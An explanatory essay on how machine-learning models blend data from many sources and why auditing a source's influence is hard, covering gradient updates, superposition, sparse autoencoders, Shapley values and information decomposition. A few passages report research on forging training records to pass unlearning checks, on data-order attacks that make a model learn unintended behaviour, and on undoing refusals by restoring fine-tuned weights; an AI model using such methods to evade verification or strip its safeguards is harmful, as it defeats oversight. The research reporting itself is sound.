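# How machine-learning models combine data from many sources, and how to audit the result

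## Where data from different sources meets in a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Engineers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes out the rules for recognising junk mail or risky borrowers. The examples usually come from more than one place. A recommender system depends on the clicks of millions of users, and a language model depends on web pages, books and archives by a great many writers. A source is any person, organisation or collection that supplies data. An investigator can treat a source of any size, from one customer to a whole bank, as a single unit.

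The system produces a single score or paragraph of text, usually with nothing to show whose data shaped it, so it is hard to tell how one source affected the result. A customer may want to know whether her phone records led a lender to reject her loan application. A bank may suspect that a rival trained a model on its customers' data. Both need someone to examine the system and report a finding that others can check.

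### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender makes small personal loans. When Ana applies for one, the lender gathers her credit-bureau file (past loans, card balances, late payments), her bank transactions, and her phone records. Its scoring model combines these into one number, the probability that she will default (fail to repay) within a year. The lender refuses anyone above 6%. It built the model from the records of 200,000 past borrowers, 50,000 from each of four banks, A, B, C and D. For each borrower, it had the same kinds of records as for Ana and knew whether the borrower had repaid.

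Phone records predict whether people repay credit. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, matched call records to the repayment of credit from a South American telecom company. The riskiest fifth of customers, judged by phone behaviour, were 2.8 times as likely to default as the least risky fifth. Among people with thin financial histories, the phone-based method outperformed models built on credit-bureau data. Lenders also commonly pool data on borrowers from other lenders. The American lending company Upstart reports in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that it joined data on its past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. Its training data passed 100 million repayment events that year.

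Applicants like Ana and past borrowers both have a stake in the lender's model. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) calls the applicants decision-subjects and the past borrowers data-subjects. Ana knows that she applied, but the past borrowers may not know that a model exists.

### What training does

The lender's model is a neural network, a function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curve or threshold to the sum. The designers fix the layout, and training sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a search for the weights whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the known answers. A loss function measures the deviation, and the usual search method is gradient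 descent.

One training step is simple enough to calculate by hand if the model has only one weight *w* and one input variable (one item of information about a case). Let *x* be the share of last year's payments that a borrower missed, and let the model predict a default probability of *w* times *x*, with *w* starting at 0.4. Two past borrowers each missed half their payments, so the model predicts 0.2 for both. Bank A's borrower defaulted (the right answer was 1) and Bank B's borrower repaid (the right answer was 0). With squared error as the loss, the losses are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34.

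The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as *w* rises. For this model it equals 2(*wx* − *y*)*x*, where *y* is the right answer. That gives −0.8 for Bank A's borrower and +0.2 for Bank B's, an average of −0.3. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 0.4 to 0.43, and the average loss falls from 0.34 to about 0.33. Real training does this for every weight in the network and repeats it over all the examples, usually many times. The developers then test the model on cases they had held back from training.

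Some popular models are built from decision trees instead of a fixed set of weights. XGBoost, which many lenders use, adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the borrowers' data jointly shapes these trees.

### Three places where sources meet

Data from different sources meets long before training, in the data pipeline, the programs that collect records, join them and turn them into input variables. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built real credit models much like the invented lender's. The compilers of their dataset linked a US credit bureau's files to bank-account histories from a data aggregator, a company that gathers account data from many banks. They matched records using loan accounts that appeared in both sources, dropped ambiguous matches, such as loans with joint owners, and ended with 750,266 people.

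Joining tables in this way need not hide anything, since an engineer can label every column with its origin. Turning raw values into categories or scores hides more. The aggregator in Zhao and Cochran's data used its own models, built from millions of transactions, to sort each payment into one of 64 categories, such as salary, rent or refund. If the invented lender buys data of this kind, the "monthly salary" column holds Ana's deposits but also reflects the accounts of many strangers, because their transactions shaped the model that classed her deposits as salary. The lender may never learn who they were. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that organisations usually can't see where data came from or where it goes beyond their own boundaries.

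During training, data from different sources is combined in the model's weights. The weight rose from 0.4 to 0.43 because data from Bank A's borrower raised it by 0.04 and data from Bank B's borrower lowered it by 0.01. The model stores only the resulting 0.43. In the lender's full network, data from all 200,000 borrowers adjusts one shared set of weights.

A model takes in many input variables at once when it makes a decision. *Predicting complex user behavior from CDR based social networks* (CDR stands for call detail records) describes an earlier credit model that outperformed bureau scores by using thousands of weak predictors from call records and demographic data. With so many weak predictors, no single one has to account for a score, and the effect of one can depend on the others. For example, Ana's phone records may affect her score a good deal if her bureau file is nearly empty but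 hardly at all if it is full.

Language models combine documents in much the same way. An AI office assistant that searches a company's files before it answers may put passages from five colleagues' documents into one input and write one paragraph from them. Those passages are run-time data, which a system reads when it answers. Ana's own records are also run-time data, while the records of Bank A's past borrowers are training data and affect her case only through the model's weights.

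### Four questions for an auditor

In an audit, someone independent compares evidence with stated criteria and reaches a judgement that others can check. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard on the subject, calls for verifiable evidence. Its principles are meant to let auditors working separately reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

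*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an AI audit to be an independent assessment with a named target, stated expectations and accountability as its aim. The lender's own staff could qualify if they were independent enough of the team that built the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a more demanding kind of audit for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify safety and security claims. An audit's success also depends on the system being audited. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the design features and processes that make an audit possible. A lender that logged the origin of every record has a more auditable system than one with the same model and no logs.

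"Whose data did this?" is too vague to audit because it doesn't specify what evidence would count for or against an answer. It can mean any of four questions: was this source used, how much did it count, what would have happened without it, and was its use permitted? Suppose the lender's model puts Ana's risk of default at 8%, and the lender refuses her. An auditor with full access might find the following.

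| Source | Used? | How much did it count? | Without it? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's phone records | Yes | Added 1 point to her risk | 7%, still refused | No: she agreed to fraud checks only |
| Ana's bank transactions | Yes | Added 3 points | 5%, accepted | Yes |
| Bank C's past borrowers | Yes, in training | A lot for self-employed applicants, nothing for Ana, who has a salary | 8%, still refused | No: Bank C's contract had lapsed |

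The phone company's data was used without permission, but it did not cause Ana's loan to be denied. Her bank transactions did, and the lender had every right to use them. If the auditor reported only that both sources "were used", the report would be true but nearly useless to her. Bank C has a good complaint about its contract, and the model's accuracy for the self-employed depends heavily on its borrowers' data, but removing that data would not help Ana. Measuring the model cannot settle the last column, which depends on contracts, consent and law.

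Real figures show a similar gap between a source's use and its importance. Zhao and Cochran measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Their machine-learning model scored 0.8831 on bureau data alone and 0.8854 with bank data added, a gain of only 0.0023. The same kind of bank data added 0.0042 to a simpler model whose only other input was a conventional credit score. So how much a source adds to accuracy depends partly on what other data the model has.

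The benefit of adding a data source also depends on the applicant. At a cautious cut-off, adding bank data to the machine-learning model raised approvals from about 67.7% of applicants to 68.2%, a small average gain that changed the decision for some people. Zhao and Cochran's sample included few people with little or no credit history, and they believe the bank data would have helped more if there had been more of them. That seems likely, given how much phone records helped people with thin credit files.

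"Without it" also needs care, because deleting a record does not always change the model. If one of Bank C's borrowers asks the lender to delete her file, the lender can do so quickly, but the model will go on scoring applicants exactly as before. Tomsett and colleagues note that a neural network's weights change only on retraining. In a nearest-neighbour model, the deletion would take effect immediately, because the model scores each applicant by looking up the most similar past cases.

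### Two kinds of opacity

People often call machine-learning models opaque, which can mean that they don't know whose data led a model to compute what it does, or that they don't know what it computes in the first place. In the second case, they don't know which facts about Ana raise her score or how those facts combine.

It is possible to know where a model's data came from without understanding how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. If the lender trained a huge network only on Bank A's borrowers, everyone would know which bank's data shaped it, but perhaps nobody could explain how it arrives at a score. With the one-weight model, anyone can see that it computes 0.43 times the share of missed payments, but nobody can tell from the 0.43 that Bank A's borrower pushed it up and Bank B's pushed it down.

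Philosophers have names for roughly this pair. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adopts Søgaard's terms. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why in general it gives the outputs it does, and training opacity when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity from learning opacity in a similar way. Their learning opacity is broader because it covers anything people fail to understand about how weights change during training, including matters such as the speed of convergence, which may have nothing to do with data sources. Stein and Raidl stress that even designers with full access to the training process can fail to understand it.

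The training procedure itself is not mysterious. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. People don't understand the outcome of running it at scale.

The distinction matters because people can mistake an answer about what the model computes for an answer about sources. The lender might tell Ana, correctly, that her irregular income raised her score. She still wouldn't know whether Bank A's borrowers or Bank C's made irregular income count as a risk. Retraining can raise both questions at once. Suppose the lender adds a fifth bank's borrowers, and the new version of the model refuses an applicant whom the old version would have accepted on identical records. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls the inability to explain such a change "update opacity" and treats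 it as a kind of inference opacity. An auditor would also want to know whether the fifth bank's data caused the change.

Some ignorance about sources comes from missing records rather than from training. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe "unwitting opacity", where the people who build and run a system do not think to record relevant parts of the process. A lender that never recorded which bank supplied which rows has this problem before training begins. Better records would fix it, but they would not separate the effects of 200,000 borrowers' data on the same weights.

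## Why a trained model keeps no record of its sources

After the training step, the lending model's single weight was 0.43, with no record that the two borrowers' data had pushed it in opposite directions. Large networks lose information about their sources in the same way, because of a rule from elementary calculus.

### Each update is a sum over examples

Gradient descent reduces a total loss: the loss on the first example, plus the loss on the second, and so on. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so every update adds together one gradient per example:

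new *w* = *w* − step size × (gradient from example 1 + gradient from example 2 + …)

Large networks are usually trained on small groups of examples called minibatches. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual update rule, which sums the gradients of the examples in a minibatch and divides by the number of examples. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the final weights equal their starting values plus a very long series of these updates.

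Suppose a model is a single number *w* that starts at 0 and should predict how many late payments a borrower makes in a year. Two sources each report a figure, *y*₁ and *y*₂. If the loss is half the squared error, each source's gradient is *w* − *y*. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

*w* ← *w* − 0.1 × [(*w* − *y*₁) + (*w* − *y*₂)] = *w* − 0.1 × [2*w* − (*y*₁ + *y*₂)]

The reports affect training only through their total. Sources reporting 1 and 6 therefore produce exactly the same run as sources reporting 2 and 5, although the individual pushes on *w* differ.

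| Step | *w* before | Pushes from sources reporting 1 and 6 | Pushes from sources reporting 2 and 5 | *w* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.1 and +0.6 | +0.2 and +0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.03 and +0.53 | +0.13 and +0.43 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.26 | −0.026 and +0.474 | +0.074 and +0.374 | 1.708 |

In both runs, *w* moves toward 3.5, the average report. An investigator who has only *w* can't tell the runs apart, even if she has its value at every step. But if she also knows that there were two sources and that one reported 1, she can work out that the other reported 6. An ordinary training log would also help, because the loss at 3.5 is 6.25 in one run and 2.25 in the other. From a loss of 6.25 and the total, she could deduce that the reports were 1 and 6, though not which source sent which.

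### The addition problem

The comparison of 1 + 6 with 2 + 5 comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that works on ways to use private data without handing it over. Its position paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) calls the loss of traceability "the addition problem". Deep learning uses addition to merge features, combine gradients and update weights, and the paper describes the effect as "irreversibly entangling inputs". OpenMined proposes replacing some of these additions with designs that keep sources separate.

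The paper also argues that tracing is infeasible because the number of paths from data to weights grows too quickly. With *w* weights, *n* examples and *t* steps, there can be as many as (*w* × *n*)^*t* paths. A network with 10,000 weights, trained on 200,000 borrowers, could have up to 4 × 10¹⁸ after two steps. This is a good reason not to list every path, but an auditor can find out what a source did without listing them, by training the model again without that source. Retraining runs each step once, however many paths there are.

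The analogy with 7 also overstates how ambiguous large models are. A network's gradient has a separate component for every weight, so two different minibatches give the same update only if their gradients match in every component. Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can find substitute minibatches whose gradients nearly match those of the originals, and so produce a training record that leads to almost the same model without the data in question. They call this forging. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forging methods don't match the gradients closely enough to get past a verifier.

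*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds how often two data points' gradients can match by chance. Under mild assumptions, the volume of data points whose gradient lies within a tolerance ε of a target gradient shrinks like ε^((*d*−*r*)/2), where *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20, halving the tolerance cuts the bound about a thousandfold. Realistic data would almost never produce such a match by accident, and a forger would have to use odd-looking data that statistical tests could detect.

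So the weights of a large network may narrow down the training data far more than a sum of 7 narrows down the two numbers added to get it. But these results concern a verifier who has a list of the supposed training data and checks it step by step. Someone with only the finished weights has neither that list nor a record of the training steps.

### Shared weights and earlier updates

In the one-number model, a developer could record how each source changed the number, as in the table above. Such a record is much harder to interpret for a large network, partly because all topics share the same weights. In a language model, training on a recipe and training on a court ruling adjust many of the same weights.

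Every gradient also depends on the weights at that moment, and so on all the earlier updates. The source that reported 1 pushes *w* up in the first two steps and down in the third, because by then the other source has pushed *w* above 1. Its three pushes add up to 0.104, but if the developer trains without that source, *w* ends at 1.626 instead of 1.708, a difference of 0.082. The two figures differ because each push also changed the size of the other source's later pushes. Thudi and colleagues describe a method called amnesiac machine learning that deletes data by subtracting its entries in such a ledger. They note that the deleted data still influenced the decisions that led to the final model.

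The order of the sources also affects the result. If the model trains on them one at a time, 1 followed by 6 gives *w* = 0.69 after one pass, and 6 followed by 1 gives 0.64. The total alone no longer determines the result, although different pairs can still give the same *w* (2 followed by 5.1 also gives 0.69). In a large network, order can have drastic effects. Thudi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others in which an attacker who controlled only the order of the data could stop a model from learning, or make it learn behaviour that was not in the dataset.

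### More features than dimensions

The parts of a finished network overlap, so it is difficult to avoid these problems by looking inside it for parts that belong to particular sources.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 20 units produces 20 numbers, which fix a point in a 20-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an internal feature (a pattern that stands for some property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in that space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the point lies in that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Networks can use these directions to store more features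 than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

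Arranging the features in a pentagon creates false signals, called interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully present, each of its neighbours appears to be 31% present. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This fails when both neighbours of a feature are fully present, because the false reading is then 0.62. Superposition is worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together.

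*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) both use a larger toy model, which stores 100 features in 20 hidden units. The network compresses its input *x* to *h* = *Wx* and rebuilds it as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. *W* contains 2,000 weights. Multiplying *W*ᵀ by *W* gives the 10,000 effective connections between input features and output features. A network that copied its input perfectly would have 100 ones, linking each feature to itself, and 9,900 zeros. Twenty hidden units are too few to produce that many zeros, so some unrelated features end up connected. Olah and colleagues call these connections interference weights.

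Interference affects what the network does. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool with tiny changes to the input, since small amounts of many overlapping features can add up to a large false signal. But interference need not reflect anything in the data. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random start, the useful connections reappeared but the interference weights were different.

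This can mislead an auditor. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model trained on real text and looked at the direct connections from the text fragment "IN" to possible next fragments. The strongest was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. An auditor who took that connection for a trace of the training data would search for training text that doesn't exist.

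Removing such connections still leaves far too many to read one by one. Turner and colleagues expanded the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million effective connections. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, but they estimate that tens of millions of helpful connections remain.

### Why an internal feature is not a source

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for separating overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector *h* into a long list *z* of mostly zeros, then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of directions, one for each non-zero entry. Its loss penalises bad reconstructions and, in the standard version, too many non-zero entries. Each entry is a candidate internal feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate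 it most. Early studies found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

A feature for legal terminology corresponds to a property of text, and that text may have come from court archives, contracts, novels or forum posts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, identical except for their random starting points, on the language model GPT-2. The features that reappeared in nearly every run were active on average at 0.44% of tokens (words or fragments of words). At that rate, a feature would be active at 440,000 places in a collection of 100 million tokens, and those places could easily be spread across many thousands of documents.

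A document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, so counting activations doesn't show which documents the feature came from. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied origins directly, mainly those of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, these heads raise the probability of B when A appears again. The researchers ranked training samples by their effect on the heads, using influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining. They then retrained small models from the Pythia family with up to 10% of the samples blocked. Blocking the highest-ranked samples delayed the heads' formation or temporarily weakened them, while blocking the same number at random made almost no difference.

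This traces the induction heads to their sources only in part. The heads eventually reached similar strength without the most influential samples, and they still began to form when a random 95% of the samples had no effect on the weights. The top tenth of samples accounted for at most half of the total influence. Those samples were mostly repetitive material such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and strings of gibberish, spread evenly through the training data. Chen and colleagues call the formation of these heads a "collective property" of the training data. A publisher's books would have helped create the induction heads, along with most of the rest of the corpus.

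Even better tools for tracing outputs to a model's internal parts do not identify the sources behind them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's components by how much an output depends on them, using a method that leads a public benchmark for the task. The paper also applies the method to the weight changes made by fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general language model into an assistant. Restoring 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to stop it refusing requests. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the refusals depended on those changes and turn to the fine-tuning data, but she would still not know which of the people or datasets behind the fine-tuning were responsible.

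### Features in networks that never saw any data

Another reason for caution about labelled features comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then tried to use it to pick out the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and in the largest model the two sets of scores overlapped.

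A fully random network has learned nothing from any source, so if its features can score well, a good score can't show that a feature came from a source's data. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and that a random network may preserve this structure. However, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also clearer in small models.

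Later studies have mostly added to the doubt. Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network, fixing some of the autoencoder's parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were common ones. This is a problem for tracing sources, because a feature that only one small source contributed would probably be rare.

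The scores also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that some standard metrics fall as an autoencoder trains. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which tested autoencoders on images, found that one metric ranked an untrained autoencoder above trained ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues report a more encouraging result. The features that kept reappearing across their 96 runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token, so an auditor has good reason to prefer them to features that appear only once. But reappearance shows only that the method finds the same feature again in the same network. An auditor still needs a comparison with a random network to test whether training created the feature.

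Comparisons of this kind can also support a finding. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) shifts a model's activations much more than they normally vary between runs. The shift was just as clear when random directions replaced the autoencoder's learned ones, with *z*-scores of −16.4 and −15.9. The control used only one random set, but it suggests that fine-tuning leaves a real trace that can be detected without the learned features.

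### What can be recovered with the training records

OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* presents the addition problem in its strongest form. It claims that conventional AI systems "mathematically delete information linking source and prediction", and that looking for the source afterwards doesn't solve the problem.

Someone who has only a trained model's weights will find almost no record of its sources, though there are some accidental traces. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model that its developers fine-tuned in six stages. The model's average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. If a lender had trained a model on its four banks' records one bank at a time, a similar trace might suggest which bank came last, but shuffling the records together would leave no such order to find. Models can also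 memorise passages of their training data, but a passage may have been in several collections, so it doesn't identify the one that supplied it.

The claim fails for someone who kept the right records. In the one-number model, a developer who still has the two reports can drop the 6 and train again, and *w* will approach 1 instead of 3.5. A developer can do the same with a real network if they kept the data, its order, the starting weights, the settings and the code. Chen and colleagues did this with Pythia, whose developers had published these details. Thudi and colleagues describe a training log, called a proof of learning, that holds intermediate versions of the model along with the data and settings for each update. A verifier can use it to recompute individual steps, allowing for small numerical differences between computers.

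OpenMined's objection to influence functions, that they try to recover information addition has already destroyed, has a similar weakness. The formula takes the training example itself as an input, so the investigator must already have the data and doesn't need to extract it from the weights. Influence functions can still be wrong, because they approximate the effect of retraining.

So the auditor's problem is partly mathematical and partly a matter of records and money. Even with perfect records, adding up a source's pushes on the weights and retraining without that source can give different figures for its influence. Money limits how often anyone can retrain. The invented lender could afford four extra training runs, each leaving out one bank, but the developer of a large language model could not do the same for every website it used. Even for Pythia models with at most 160 million weights,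 Chen and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute influence scores over the whole training corpus, so they covered only the period in which the heads formed.

Keeping records takes less work than calculating attribution, but the available tools don't combine the two. *Traceprop* (2026) reviews software for training data attribution and finds that none of it connects to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what it passed through. Tools that track data through a pipeline, such as MLflow and DVC, don't produce attribution scores. A lender could therefore calculate that row 81,204 had a large effect on Ana's score and still not know which bank supplied the row.

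## Why credit cannot always be divided among sources

Suppose the lender kept perfect records and can retrain its model as often as an auditor asks. The auditor can then measure how accurate the model is when trained on any combination of sources. She may still be unable to say how much each source contributed, because the same measurements can be consistent with several answers.

### Two sources and ten points

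A model classifies 70% of borrowers correctly without sources A and B, and 80% with both, so there are ten percentage points to credit to the two sources. If A and B hold copies of the same loan records, either one alone raises accuracy to 80% and adding the other changes nothing, which is called redundancy. Suppose instead that A holds the incomes of some new borrowers and B holds the record of which of them repaid. In this case, called synergy, the model needs both sources to learn from these borrowers, so either one alone leaves accuracy at 70%.

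Leave-one-out, the obvious test, retrains the model without one source and measures how far accuracy falls. In the redundant case, a model without A still has B and scores 80%, so A's credit is 80 − 80 = 0, and so is B's. The credits sum to zero, although the two sources together add 10 points. In the synergistic case, removing either source lowers accuracy to 70%, so each gets a credit of 10 points, and the sum is 20, twice the actual gain.

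The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could join. In the redundant case, A and B each add 10 when joining first and 0 when joining second, for an average of 5. In the synergistic case, each adds 0 when joining first and 10 when joining second, which also averages 5.

| Measure | Redundant: A, B | Synergistic: A, B | Question it answers |
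|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | What would this source add if we had neither? |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | What would we lose without it? |
| Shapley value | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | How could we divide the ten points between the two? |

All of these figures are correct. If Bank A threatens to withdraw its data, the lender needs the leave-one-out figure. If both banks might withdraw, the lender has to test the model without either bank's data, which lowers performance by ten points in either case. Adding the two leave-one-out figures doesn't give that number. Shapley values suit a lender that has a fixed sum to divide between the banks. They are a bad guide to the effect of removing data, since the model loses either 0 or 10 points without A's data, not the 5 points that Shapley values assign to A.

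### What the Shapley value assumes

With *n* sources, and *v* for the accuracy that a set of sources produces, the Shapley value of source *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(the sources before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(the sources before *i*)]

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, give the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The shares must add up to the whole gain (efficiency). Two sources that add the same amount to every combination of the others must get equal shares (symmetry). A source that never adds anything must get nothing. If the measure of performance is a weighted sum of two others, each source's share must be the same weighted sum of its shares under those two. In the example above, efficiency and symmetry alone require a split of 5 and 5, because the shares must be equal and add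 up to ten. The formula therefore gives the same split whether the sources are redundant or synergistic.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Leave-one-out works badly for them, and the paper recommends Shapley values as "more accurate and fair". Shapley values may well be fairer, but calling them "more accurate" assumes that there is a true share to approximate, and the accuracy measurements don't contain one.

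Zheng and colleagues challenge even the fairness of this division, pointing out that a middleman who merely duplicates a dataset takes half of its creators' credit. If three parties hold copies, each gets a third, so one of two holders can raise its share from 5 points to 6.7 by registering its copy under two names. They propose dropping symmetry and counting original data before anything derived from it. In the redundant case, A as the original then gets 10 and B gets 0. However, the same rule gives A 0 and B 10 in the synergistic case, only because B is counted second. Someone also has to decide which data counts as original, based on history and perhaps on law.

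Other measures drop efficiency. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that this allows a family of values, many of which rank sources just as usefully. One of them, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every combination of the other sources. With three identical copies, each copy adds ten points only when both of the others are absent, which is one combination in four. Each copy therefore gets 2.5 points, and a quarter of the gain is left unassigned. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants a ranking, but it would matter to a lender dividing a payment.

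A single score also can't show how a source's value changes as other sources are added. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a pool of data made up of equal groups of interchangeable points. Leave-one-out gives every point a score of zero, and Shapley gives every point the same small score. A buyer who can afford ten points from ten such groups and picks them by score is in effect choosing at random, and will cover about 6.5 groups on average. Picking each point for what it adds to those already chosen covers all ten. In an experiment with ten groups, picking by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups, while picking by added value at each step covered 9.7. So even if the parties agree on how to divide credit for an existing model, that division is a poor guide to which data to buy next.

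### Splitting information into kinds

An auditor could report how much information the sources share, how much only one source provides, and how much is available only when sources are combined, instead of dividing credit among them. Partial information decomposition attempts this using Shannon's mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

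Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split what two sources tell about a target into four parts: redundant information, information unique to A, information unique to B, and synergistic information. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

- what A tells = redundant + unique to A
- what B tells = redundant + unique to B
- what both tell together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

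If the target is a fair coin flip and sources A and B are both copies of it, each source provides one bit of information about the target, and together they still provide only one. If no part of the division can be negative, that bit must be entirely redundant. In an example of synergy, A and B are independent fair coin flips and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing either source alone leaves the odds even, but knowing both determines the target, so the whole bit is synergistic.

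Those examples are unusually easy. In general there are three equations and four unknowns, and Shannon's theory has no fourth equation. Subtracting the information A and B provide separately from the information they provide together gives only synergy minus redundancy, so a system with equal amounts of both gives the same result as a system with neither.

Williams and Beer closed the gap with a measure of redundancy. For each possible outcome of the target, they find how much information each source provides about it, take the smaller amount, and average over the outcomes. In an early critique, *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure doesn't fully capture the idea of redundancy and offered a geometric alternative. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known counterexample,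 in which sources A and B are independent coin flips and the target is the pair of them. Each source provides one bit about every outcome, so the smaller amount is always one bit, and the measure gives one bit of redundancy even though the coins are independent.

| Target | A tells | B tells | Both tell | Redundant | Unique to A, B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
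| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Pair of coins, by Williams and Beer's measure | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Pair of coins, as critics would expect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The measure treats equal amounts of information as the same information. A lender using it could therefore conclude that income records and phone records overlap when they contain different facts.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the problem since 2010, with no consensus on the best. Better definitions are unlikely to bring full agreement, because some of the properties people want contradict each other. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that no decomposition can have all three of the following properties, which ordinary information has: no part is negative, relabelling the data changes nothing,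 and the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known (the chain rule).

The conflict appears even with two independent, fair coins, A and B, as the sources. Suppose the target consists of A's result and whether the coins match. If we consider A's result first, the sources share no information about it, because B gives none. Once A's result is known, source A adds nothing about the match, so the total shared information is zero. If we consider the match first, the sources again share nothing, because neither coin alone gives any information about it. But once we know whether the coins match, either coin is enough to determine A's result, so they share one bit. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on which part of the target we consider first.

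The vocabulary is still useful to auditors, and the extreme cases are clear. But the number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. The lender's four banks would produce 166 parts, with only 15 equations to determine their values. The method also describes the information in the data, which a model may not have used.

### Responsibility when there is a backup

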